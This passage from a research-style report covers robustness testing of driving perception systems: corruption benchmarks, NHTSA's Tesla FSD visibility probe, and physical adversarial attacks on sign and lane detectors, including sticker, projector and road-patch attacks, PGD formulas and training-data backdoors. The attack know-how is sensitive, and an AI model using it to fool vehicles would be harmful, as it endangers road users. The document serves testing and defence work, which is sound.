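| Random (Gaussian) noise | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| Scaling | 96.9% | 89.0% |
| A limited number of pixels, changed to any extent ($L_0$) | 96.8% | 61.3% |
| Uniform brightness | 96.6% | 93.9% |
| Uneven brightness | 56.1% | 37.4% |
| One sticker on the sign | 27.2% | 33.8% |
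| Every pixel, changed slightly ($L_\infty$) | 2.1% | 53.5% |

In most rows of the table, the more accurate network is also the more robust one, but small changes to every pixel reverse the order. The more accurate network, which was pre-trained, withstood these changes on only about one image in fifty. Berghoff and colleagues attribute the differences between the networks partly to their structure and input resolution, although the tests made allowance for resolution. The pre-trained network works on images of 299 by 299 pixels and the other on 32 by 32, so it takes in about 87 times as many values, and tiny changes may have more room to add up. Rain and dirt are unlikely to produce exactly the harmful pattern, so this row is more relevant to deliberate attacks than to weather.

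Uneven brightness is common, though. A uniform change makes the whole image lighter or darker, as dusk does. An uneven change makes some parts lighter and others darker, as when sunlight reflects off half a sign. With uneven changes, the pre-trained network's score fell from 96.6 to 56.1 per cent. The team had varied overall brightness during training. It found that a network's weak points corresponded at least partly to what its training images lacked, so the high scores for rotation and hue are partly due to training on such changes.

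Neither network was robust to a single sticker on a sign, and such stickers are common in cities. The test varied the sticker's position, size and angle, and an image failed if any placement caused an error, so the scores don't mean that a random sticker would fool the networks about seven times in ten.

Real conditions also occur together. In one example, 94.7 per cent of images passed when shifted and 93.0 per cent passed when rescaled, but only 85.5 per cent passed when both changes were applied. The separate failures cover at most 5.3 + 7.0 = 12.3 per cent of the images, while 14.5 per cent failed the combined test. If the separate and combined tests used the same ranges, at least 2.2 per cent of the images failed only when the changes were combined, and testing one change at a time would miss these failures.

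The team also looked at which images failed. For the "priority road" sign, the self-trained network's failures included pictures with direct sunlight, very low brightness, an object in front of the sign, or a background that resembled it. Such a list helps developers decide which pictures to collect more of, which is harder with a score alone. Berghoff and colleagues had few resources for training and expected carmakers' networks to be more robust on average, so the figures for these two networks don't show how robust the networks in cars on sale are.

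### Detecting objects in damaged images

A detector finds signs, pedestrians and lorries in the full scene, draws a box around each one, and gives the box a label and a confidence. Testers usually grade detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most of the objects and draws few wrong boxes.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, extended this to damaged images. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, and averaged the results. For $m$ corruptions at $k$ levels each, with $P_{c,s}$ for the detector's performance under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and its ratio to clean performance (rPC) are

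$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{c=1}^{m}\sum_{s=1}^{k}P_{c,s},\qquad \text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A detector might score 40 on clean images, 36 in light fog, 28 in heavy fog, 24 under light noise and 8 under heavy noise. It averages 32 in fog and 16 under noise, so its mean performance under corruption (mPC) is 24. Its relative performance under corruption (rPC) is 24/40, or 60 per cent.

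In results from 2019, Faster R-CNN, then a standard detector, kept about 60 per cent of its performance on a collection of simple everyday photographs. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects, its score fell from 36.4 to 12.2, a third of its original value. Stronger detectors of the time did better. On COCO, another set of everyday photographs, one kept 65 per cent of its performance, compared with about half for Faster R-CNN.

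Ranking detectors by the ratio alone can favour the worse one. Michaelis and colleagues retrained the Cityscapes detector on street scenes repainted in the textures of random paintings, to make it rely more on shape. The ratio rose from 33 to 51 per cent, partly because clean performance dropped to 28.5. When they trained it on both repainted and original scenes, the ratio was lower, at 47 per cent, but the detector did better on clean images (36.3 against 28.5) and on corrupted ones (17.2 against 14.7).

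The average is also limited because it gives heavy image compression the same weight as snow. The 15 corruptions include snow, frost and fog but not rain, so a carmaker whose ODD includes rain would have to add it. The amount a corruption changes the pixels is also a poor predictor of the harm it does. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog, which changes the whole image, did less damage than impulse noise, which changes a few pixels drastically.

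The benchmark's corruptions must also stay out of the training data, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector handles damage absent from that data. Carmakers, however, have good reason to train on rain, and a rain test then measures only how the detector handles a familiar condition. Testers should therefore reserve some forms of damage that the developers have not used.

### When a camera or lidar fails

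Planning a path requires the distance to surrounding objects, so a car's detectors place boxes around them in three dimensions, using cameras, lidar or both. Tests of these detectors cover hardware faults as well as weather. Researchers made KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C by applying 27 corruptions to three public driving datasets, according to the review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024). The Robo3D test suite covers only lidar, according to *MultiCorrupt* (2024), which introduces a suite for detectors that combine lidar with cameras.

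*RoboBEV* (2023) tests models that merge the views of several cameras into a map seen from above. One such model scored 0.495 on clean data, measured by the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1. Its score dropped to 0.336 when some cameras went dead and to 0.249 when some video frames were lost.

Those numbers understate the loss, because accurate boxes around other objects do not protect a pedestrian the car failed to detect. Half of the nuScenes score is mean average precision, which reflects how many objects the model finds. The other half measures how accurate the boxes around those objects are, for example in position, size and speed. With dead cameras, mean average precision fell from 0.351 to 0.116, a loss of two thirds, while the combined score fell by only one third.

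*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) expanded the same suite to 33 models, with separate tests for camera and lidar failure. It covered eight corruptions at three severities, but this version also left out rain.

Carmakers often fit several kinds of sensor so that one can make up for another. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports that the leading detectors combining lidar and cameras at the time relied so heavily on lidar that they tended to fail when it failed, and that adding the cameras brought only a marginal improvement. Newer designs may rely on the two sensors more evenly, but a second sensor can be considered a backup only after testers have switched off the first and measured how well the system still performs.

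### Results from 2025 and 2026

Competitions have since widened the range of tests. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 contest with 143 teams from 16 countries, which followed a 2024 contest on damaged driving images. One of the 2025 contest's five tracks tested whether lidar detectors still work, without retraining, when the sensors are mounted in different places on the vehicle. This matters to any supplier that sells one detector for several car models. Another track tested detectors moved between cars, drones and four-legged robots.

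The driving-with-language track tested models that answer questions about a road scene, including what the car should do next, under damaged images and other shifts. The winning team's final score was 61 per cent. In the second phase, the team's model answered every corruption question correctly but only about half of the planning questions. Kong and colleagues conclude more generally that even leading methods often perform worse under unseen conditions.

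The older suites are still in use. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (September 2026) compares recent detectors on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C across the same 27 corruptions. It scores detectors on KITTI-C by how well they find cars at moderate difficulty and on nuScenes-C by an average over ten kinds of object, so a detector's scores on the two suites aren't comparable.

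### Does simulated weather predict real weather?

In nearly all the tests so far, a program adds the weather to a clear image. Real bad weather is expensive to record and hard to compare with clear conditions, because footage of a snowy road usually shows a different road from the clear footage. The ACDC dataset partly solves this problem with images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night, in scenes similar to those of Cityscapes.

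Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used ACDC to check the simulations. They took many networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They scored each network on the 15 synthetic corruptions at medium severity and again on ACDC, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

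| Synthetic test | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, though not for every kind of weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a wider benchmark, repeats the comparison and argues that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. That conclusion is too strong for vehicles, because the correlation between scores in synthetic fog and scores in real fog is 0.349. Synthetic scores therefore account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in real ones (the square of the correlation).

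Oddly, the frost corruption, which overlays a picture of ice on the image, predicted performance in real fog better than the synthetic fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may affect a network in similar ways. Another possible reason is that some networks are better than others at almost everything, so any reasonably hard test ranks them in roughly the right order. If so, the synthetic snow may be less realistic than its high figure suggests, and the team notes that it looks different from real snow to a person.

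Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real scores would not justify a pass mark based on simulation alone. Suppose three networks score 80, 70 and 60 in simulated fog and 50, 40 and 30 in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, but with a pass mark of 55, all three pass in simulation and fail on the road. Simulated weather is a cheap way to choose between two designs, but an auditor deciding whether a car is safe in fog needs tests in real fog, at least to check the simulation.

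The study gives no figure for rain because none of its 15 corruptions simulates rain, so its results don't support the rain filter in the heavy-rain audit. The paper by Michaelis and colleagues cites another team that added synthetic rain to its training images and reported better detection in real rain. This suggests that simulated rain is useful for training, but it is little evidence that simulated rain is useful as a test.

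Tests on real recordings can also be misleading. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. It scored 27.8 in clear weather and 27.6 on images labelled "rainy", but many of those images showed only wet roads without falling rain. The small difference therefore does not show that rain has little effect. Snow lowered the score to 23.6, and a similar detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

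A test should therefore state how bad the weather was. One set of simulated fog images specifies how quickly the fog dims light with distance. By a common rule of thumb, its three densities correspond to visibility of roughly 600, 300 and 150 metres. The Cityscapes detector scored 36.4 on clear images, and 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog thickened. Stating visibility in metres, rather than as "heavy fog", lets an engineer compare the test conditions with an ODD.

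### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Weather tests on single images do not measure whether the software can also detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver in time. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does this. FSD is an ADAS, so the driver stays responsible. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, leaving FSD to rely only on cameras, and introduced software to detect degraded vision.

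NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crash reports. It closed that evaluation in March 2026 with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

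Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. However, calculating a crash rate would require the distance driven in similar conditions, which is not available, and the agency has not yet established a defect.

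NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles on the day it closed the first stage. It also listed six more incidents that may be related. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, explains that the agency has to do an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall.

Some of the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from July 2026, resemble a plan for the missing test. The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the warning software, and how long the software takes to recognise a problem and alert the driver.

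NHTSA also asks how often the software warned correctly, warned needlessly, or missed a real problem. If Tesla makes the software more sensitive, it should miss fewer cases of glare but may brake or warn for no reason, and drivers may learn to ignore the warnings. NHTSA therefore asks what happened to missed detections when Tesla tried to reduce false ones, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

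The letter also quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether they match what the system can do. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. The letter appears to be the latest public step in the case, and no recall or closure had been reported by early December.

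## How are deliberate attacks tested, and do they work on real cars?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. An attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, whereas fog alters an image without targeting the network's weak points. Deliberate changes can therefore be much harder to withstand. In BSI's case study, a pre-trained sign classifier withstood almost every rotation but hardly any of the small changes to every pixel that were chosen to do the most harm.

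Researchers have fooled sign classifiers, detectors and lane-keeping software with deliberate attacks since 2017. It is much less certain that such an attack would make a car on sale do something dangerous. Tests on whole cars have produced a few complete successes and many more failures.

### Aim, access and permitted change

A tester simulating an attack has to decide what counts as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer, such as "yield" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any answer except "stop". For detectors, a hiding attack makes the detector miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that isn't there. Fernández Llorca et al. want audits to include both targeted and untargeted attacks, because targeted ones can do more harm but are harder to carry out and work less often on unfamiliar models.

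Testers also choose between white-box and black-box access. With black-box access, they often attack a surrogate, a public model that does the same job, and then check whether the altered input also causes errors in the real target. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

The last choice is the perturbation budget. Norms such as $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ suit images, but lidar data consist of points in space. Fernández Llorca et al. note that lidar tests therefore need other measures, based on adding a consistent object to the scene.

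### Searching for the worst change

During training, engineers adjust a network's parameters $\theta$ to make its error small. In an attack, the tester keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to make the error large:

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the change and $S$ is the set of all changes within the budget. As in training, $L$ measures how far the network's output is from the label. Nobody can try every change, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8 brightness steps up or down allows up to 17 settings for each value, which gives up to $17^{3072}$ images to check.

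Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way to search. It repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number for each value in the image. That number is positive if raising the value slightly would increase the error and negative if it would reduce the error. The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the plus or minus sign, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a value starts at 100, the step size is 2 and the budget is 8. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection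 then holds it at 108.

A search like this can get stuck at a change that is bad but far from the worst. To test for this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and for each image the final errors were close together. They conjectured that other attacks using gradients would not do much better. That makes PGD a good test, but it can still miss a worse change, so a network's true worst-case accuracy may be lower than its accuracy under PGD.

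### From the computer to the street

PGD calculates exact pixel values, which a car's camera never records exactly from a printed sign. The printer shifts the colours, the light varies, and the sign grows and tilts in the image as the car approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed altered pictures from different distances and angles and found that a network classified most of the photographs correctly. They expected a car to misread an altered stop sign only within a small range of distances. They thought adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity if nobody could make one that works under most viewing conditions.

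Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it can be done, with a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of fooling the network on one image, the search maximises the average result over many viewing conditions:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]<\varepsilon.$$

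In this formula, $x'$ is the altered object, $y^{*}$ is the wrong label the tester wants, and $P$ is the probability the network gives that label. Each $t$ is one viewing condition, such as a rotation with dimmer light, drawn at random from a range $T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over those draws. The distance $d$ measures the visible difference between the altered and original objects under the same condition, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget.

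The team 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. An attack that has to work under a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger change to the object, which makes it easier for a person to notice.

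### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to road signs. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They then filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame. A classifier trained on US signs classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all the photographs and 84.8 per cent of the video frames. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, classified it as "Speed Limit 80" in the photographs from 80 per cent of the positions, and the attack succeeded on 87.5 per cent of the video frames.

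The team counted a success only if the network had read the clean sign correctly from the same position, so distance alone could not inflate the result. The test was still easier for the attacker than real driving, because the team built both classifiers, knew their parameters and cropped every image to the sign by hand. With partly random cropping, the first classifier's rate of "Speed Limit 45" answers fell to an average of 70 per cent, though 90 per cent of its answers were still wrong. Its confidence in the wrong answer was sometimes only slightly higher than in the right one. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

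A car has to detect a sign before it can classify it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which tests dots stuck to the camera instead of the sign, reports that Lu's group found leading detectors unaffected by stickers on signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method does fool a detector. The Joint Research Centre also ran a sticker test, in which a recognition system read a stop sign as an end-of-speed-limit sign.

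### Phantoms on a screen

Some attacks need no search. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) used ordinary pictures of people and signs, shown by a projector or on a screen. The detector identifies the picture correctly, but the system wrongly treats it as a real object. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and a Mobileye 630, another commercial ADAS, gave false notifications for a projected sign. The Tesla also stopped for a stop sign that appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard. In *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021), a 42-inch television on a campus road stood in for the billboard, and the sign appeared for 500 milliseconds.

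That Tesla braked even though it also had sensors that measure distance, which had no object to detect in a flat picture. Nassi and colleagues suspect a policy of playing safe when sensors disagree. This policy is reasonable because a car that braked only when all its sensors agreed would stop less often for phantoms but might also fail to brake for a pedestrian detected only by the camera. The team proposed a separate check that uses only the camera to examine an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings, and reported a true-positive rate of 99.4 per cent with no false positives.

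### Patches on the road, and attacks on lidar

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested lane centring in OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the time an average driver needs to react. Leaving the lane takes a sideways shift of 0.735 metres on a motorway or 0.285 metres on a local road.

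Fooling the lane detector on a single video frame barely moves the car, because OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn. At 45 mph, one bad frame shifts the car by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. The error has to build up over many frames, and each steering change alters what the camera records next. The team therefore calculated how the view would shift as the car turned, and searched for a dirt-like patch that would work along the whole path. In 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5 per cent of the time, in 0.903 seconds or less on average.

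In a driving simulator, every attacked car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck. A real car also hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even though automatic emergency braking was on. The real-car trials used a recorded attack replayed in the car's software, with no patch on the road. They therefore show what happens once lane detection has failed, but not how reliably a printed patch would make it fail.

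An earlier test used a car's own camera. According to the Joint Research Centre, the security group Tencent Keen Lab reported in 2019 that small stickers on the road had made a Tesla's lane assistance steer into the opposite lane. Sato and colleagues point out that the stickers were on a stretch without lane lines, which lane centring is not designed for.

There is less evidence about lidar. Fernández Llorca et al. list an attack that hides one object from the detector by adding another to the scene, but researchers demonstrated it only on a model, not on a vehicle. Testers have fewer ready-made tools for lidar than for cameras and may have to reimplement published attacks. Mistakes in doing so can weaken an attack and make the model appear robust. Fitting both lidar and cameras should make a car harder to fool, provided its software handles disagreement between them better than the Tesla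 handled the phantoms.

### Backdoors in the training data

An attacker can also tamper with the data used to train a network, before the car is built. Suppose someone adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square on them to the training set, all labelled "speed limit". The network still learns to classify normal signs, but it also learns to label a sign "speed limit" whenever the square appears. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the square is its trigger.

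An accuracy test can easily miss a backdoor, because nobody who assembles a test set knows which trigger to include. Even if 5 of 10,000 test images happened to contain the trigger and the network misread all 5, accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. Fernández Llorca et al. contrast backdoors with cruder tampering that lowers accuracy on all inputs, which developers would probably notice before production. Researchers have demonstrated backdoors in sign classifiers, lidar detectors and the lane detection of a small test vehicle. No method reliably finds backdoors in a finished network, so Fernández Llorca et al. suggest trying several methods that rest on different assumptions.

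Software updates could spread a backdoor. Manufacturers often retrain their networks on new data. The Joint Research Centre warns that an attacker who corrupted the data cars send back to the manufacturer could alter a component that then reaches many vehicles through an over-the-air update.

### Four levels of concreteness

Fernández Llorca et al. sort AI security research by how close it comes to a real car in traffic.

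| Level | What someone has shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A flaw in a type of AI used in cars, on an unrelated task | An attack on face detection |
| II | The flaw on a driving task | Graffiti that makes a network misread a sign |
| III | The flaw in a vehicle or a similar test bed | A backdoor in a small test vehicle's lane detection |
| IV | A vulnerability affecting a car on the road | No known attack |

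The levels rank the evidence rather than the harm, and they aren't stages, since a flaw can be found at Level III or IV without having been studied at Level I. The phantom trials belong at Level III because they used real cars in a controlled setting. The study's only Level IV entries are incidents such as a Tesla's crash with a truck, and these were probably accidental, according to the study.

### A fooled detector in a car that still stops

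Most research on attacks before 2023 measured how often a component failed. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, checked whether those failures would make a car run a stop sign. They printed stop signs with three published attacks, filmed them outdoors and measured how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then used those detection rates to simulate a car with object tracking, planning and braking. The best attack made its detector miss the sign 71 per cent of the time on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

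Most of the detector's misses came at distances where they did little to help the attack. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. In one test, the detector still found the altered sign in 90 per cent of frames taken 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker had the sign in memory before the car had to brake.

The 71 per cent also overstates the stickers' effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres this detector never found the clean sign either. Over the four nearer ranges, the average is about 35 per cent. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. Eykholt's team avoided this error by counting only positions from which the network recognised the clean sign.

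Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which the car still has a decision to make. The rate of stop-sign violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average, and in some settings the car ran the stop sign every time. The original rate of zero also depended partly on the settings. With gentler braking and different tracker settings, one of the original attacks caused violations in up to half the runs. An older attack, which uses a printed T-shirt to hide the pedestrian wearing it, led to collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs, and the redesigned version led to collisions in 82 per cent.

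The simulation may overstate the car's robustness because it dropped detections at random, at the measured rate for each distance. Suppose a tracker discards a sign after six missed frames in a row. If each frame has an independent 60 per cent chance of a miss, the chance of missing all six given frames is $0.6^6$, or about 5 per cent. On a real road, misses probably cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, which would make long gaps more common.

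### Four car models on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The attack did not require access to the car's recognition model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested previously published sign-hiding attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024.

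Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise a 25 mph limit, with one car doing both, giving five functions to attack. The team used three attack methods and two surrogate models against each function, for a total of 30 combinations, and tested each combination in three drives in a rooftop car park. Two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign function, hid the sign in all three runs, while the other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers had reported for transfer between public models.

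Part of the explanation may be memory. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. A hiding attack then has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack works at each with an independent probability $p$,

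$$P(\text{hide})=p^{m},\qquad P(\text{appear})=1-(1-p)^{m}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $m=5$, the hiding attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time and the appearing attack 97 per cent. The commercial tests covered only hiding, so they give little reassurance about fake signs. When the team applied a fuller version of this formula to measurements on public detectors, one method's transfer attacks scored 12.4 per cent for hiding and 64.2 per cent for appearing.

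But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that the attacks fooled did remember them. Every combination also either failed three times or succeeded three times, which suggests that the result depends less on chance than on whether a pattern suits a particular car's network.

The 6.7 per cent figure doesn't predict results on the road either. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a success rate as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, because $(1-0.63)^3\approx0.05$. The cars also drove at 5 mph for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The slow approach gives the car many more chances to detect the sign, so hiding attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds.

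### Few incidents, and defences that failed

Fernández Llorca et al. describe real attacks as scarce, which fits the pattern in security reports about cars in general. A BSI review covers 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents between February 2024 and March 2025. According to Heise's *BSI* (2025), 46 of the 59 reports that BSI classified were researchers' proofs of concept, and exploitation by criminals was still rare. The reports cover all of a car's computer systems, and many involve ordinary weaknesses such as insecure Bluetooth. Someone who wants to harm a driver has simpler methods than an adversarial sticker, such as removing a stop sign.

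But a low count of incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. If a car ran a stop sign covered in graffiti, an investigator might well record a perception error rather than an attack. Fernández Llorca et al. add that attackers face no penalty for attacks nobody can detect.

Reassuring results have also not held for long. Lu and colleagues found that printed attacks failed at changing distances, but a method called expectation over transformation then produced objects that fooled a network from most viewpoints. The simulated car that never ran a stop sign under earlier attacks ran many once the attacks accounted for its braking distance. In both cases, the earlier attacks failed because their designers hadn't allowed for these conditions.

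Many defences stop only particular attacks, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects across video frames makes attacks harder, but that carefully made examples still get through.

Adversarial training is one of the two defences that Fernández Llorca et al. regard as current standards. The other is formal verification, which can prove robustness for small networks. In adversarial training, engineers run an attack on the training images and train the network on the results:

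$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. In 2017 the best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way were 89 per cent accurate under attack on handwritten digits, but only 46 per cent on small colour photographs. They also found that the networks had to be considerably larger than those that only classify unaltered images. The protection applies to the changes in $S$, so a network trained against faint changes to every pixel may still misread a sign with a sticker.

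### Drivers, emergency brakes and end-to-end models

Testing an AI component alone leaves out the car's other safeguards. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) tests an attack on adaptive cruise control in a simulation that includes driver reactions and automatic emergency braking. The attack caused hazards 142.9 times as often as simpler ones, but the absolute risk could still be low if the simpler attacks hardly ever worked. The paper stresses how much drivers and basic safety features do to prevent attacks from succeeding. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines such interventions directly. Testers should report results with these interventions on and off, since a patch may defeat the network without causing a crash.

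With an end-to-end driving model, a white-box tester can follow the gradient from the steering to the pixels. Fernández Llorca et al. list an attack of this type, in which lines painted on the road cause wrong steering. In OpenPilot, the steering calculation that follows lane detection gives no usable gradient, so Sato and colleagues had to attack the shape of the detected lane instead. An end-to-end model may have no "stop" label to check, so the tester has to define failure by the car's path, as Sato's team did with its limit in metres. Attacks on trajectory prediction need a similar definition.

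Vision-language driving models, which answer questions about the scene or explain a manoeuvre in words, complicate testing further because an attack may change the answer without changing the planned path, or change the path while the answer still sounds sensible. A tester has to score the answer and the path separately, and ask the same question about the clean and the altered image.

### Was the attack strong enough?

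A network may survive an attack because it is robust or because the attack was poor. Fernández Llorca et al. ask for sanity checks that help to distinguish the two. Allowing the attack to make larger changes to the input should make it succeed more often, and allowing very large changes should reduce accuracy to chance. The 21 per cent accuracy in the ZF and BSI audit was hard to interpret partly because it didn't fit that pattern.

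During a PGD attack, the error should rise and then level off as the search continues. If it is still rising when the tester stops, the attack needed more steps. The tester should also start from several random points and keep the worst result for each image. White-box attacks should do at least as much damage as transfer attacks with the same budget, because an attacker who knows the parameters can always use the transferred image too. In the tests by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy on the colour photographs was 46 per cent under the strongest white-box attacks and 64 per cent under transfer attacks. If transfer attacks do more damage, the white-box attack is faulty, perhaps because the defence has made the gradients useless without making the network robust.

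In a street test, the tester first has to show that the attack works where it is supposed to. None of the teams behind the three attacks on commercial cars had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and compared their results with those in the original papers. One rebuilt attack succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with a reported 63.5 per cent. Another succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 98.8 per cent, and the third did better than the original. Without this comparison, 28 failures out of 30 might only have meant that the team had rebuilt the attacks badly. The team also drove past unaltered signs, which every car recognised in all three runs.

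An ordinary sticker of the same size, placed in the same position, would be a useful further control. A single sticker easily disrupted both classifiers in BSI's case study, so a car that misreads a carefully designed pattern might also misread a blank sticker. If it does, the tester has found a problem that ordinary vandalism can cause.

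## What happens in places and with objects the training data lacked?

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Bad weather causes one, and so does crossing a border, even on a clear day with clean cameras. If $y$ is the content of a scene and $x$ is its image, the training data follow a distribution $p(x,y)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. Either factor can change, and a scene can also contain something that has no label.

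| Shift | Driving example | What changes | How testers reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects look different | A speed limit in another country's design | $p(x\mid y)$ | Leave a country, city or sensor out of training, then test on it |
| Situations occur in different proportions | Far more cyclists than on the training routes | $p(y)$ | Test on recordings from places with different traffic |
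| An object is of a kind never seen | A sofa on the motorway | $y$ is not on the list of labels | Leave a class of object out of training, then test on images that contain it |

A vehicle that crosses a border can encounter road signs that its training data lacked. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) notes that most public sign datasets are valid only for certain countries. A classifier trained on GTSRB must assign every sign to one of 43 German types, even a foreign sign that fits none of them.

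For each region it tests, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) removes that region's dataset from the training data, along with any images of the region in other datasets. Otherwise the classifier could still learn the region's signs from those images. ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, was 92.6 per cent accurate on the paper's overall benchmark, but that benchmark leaves out no region, so the figure can't be used to predict the network's accuracy in a region missing from the training data.

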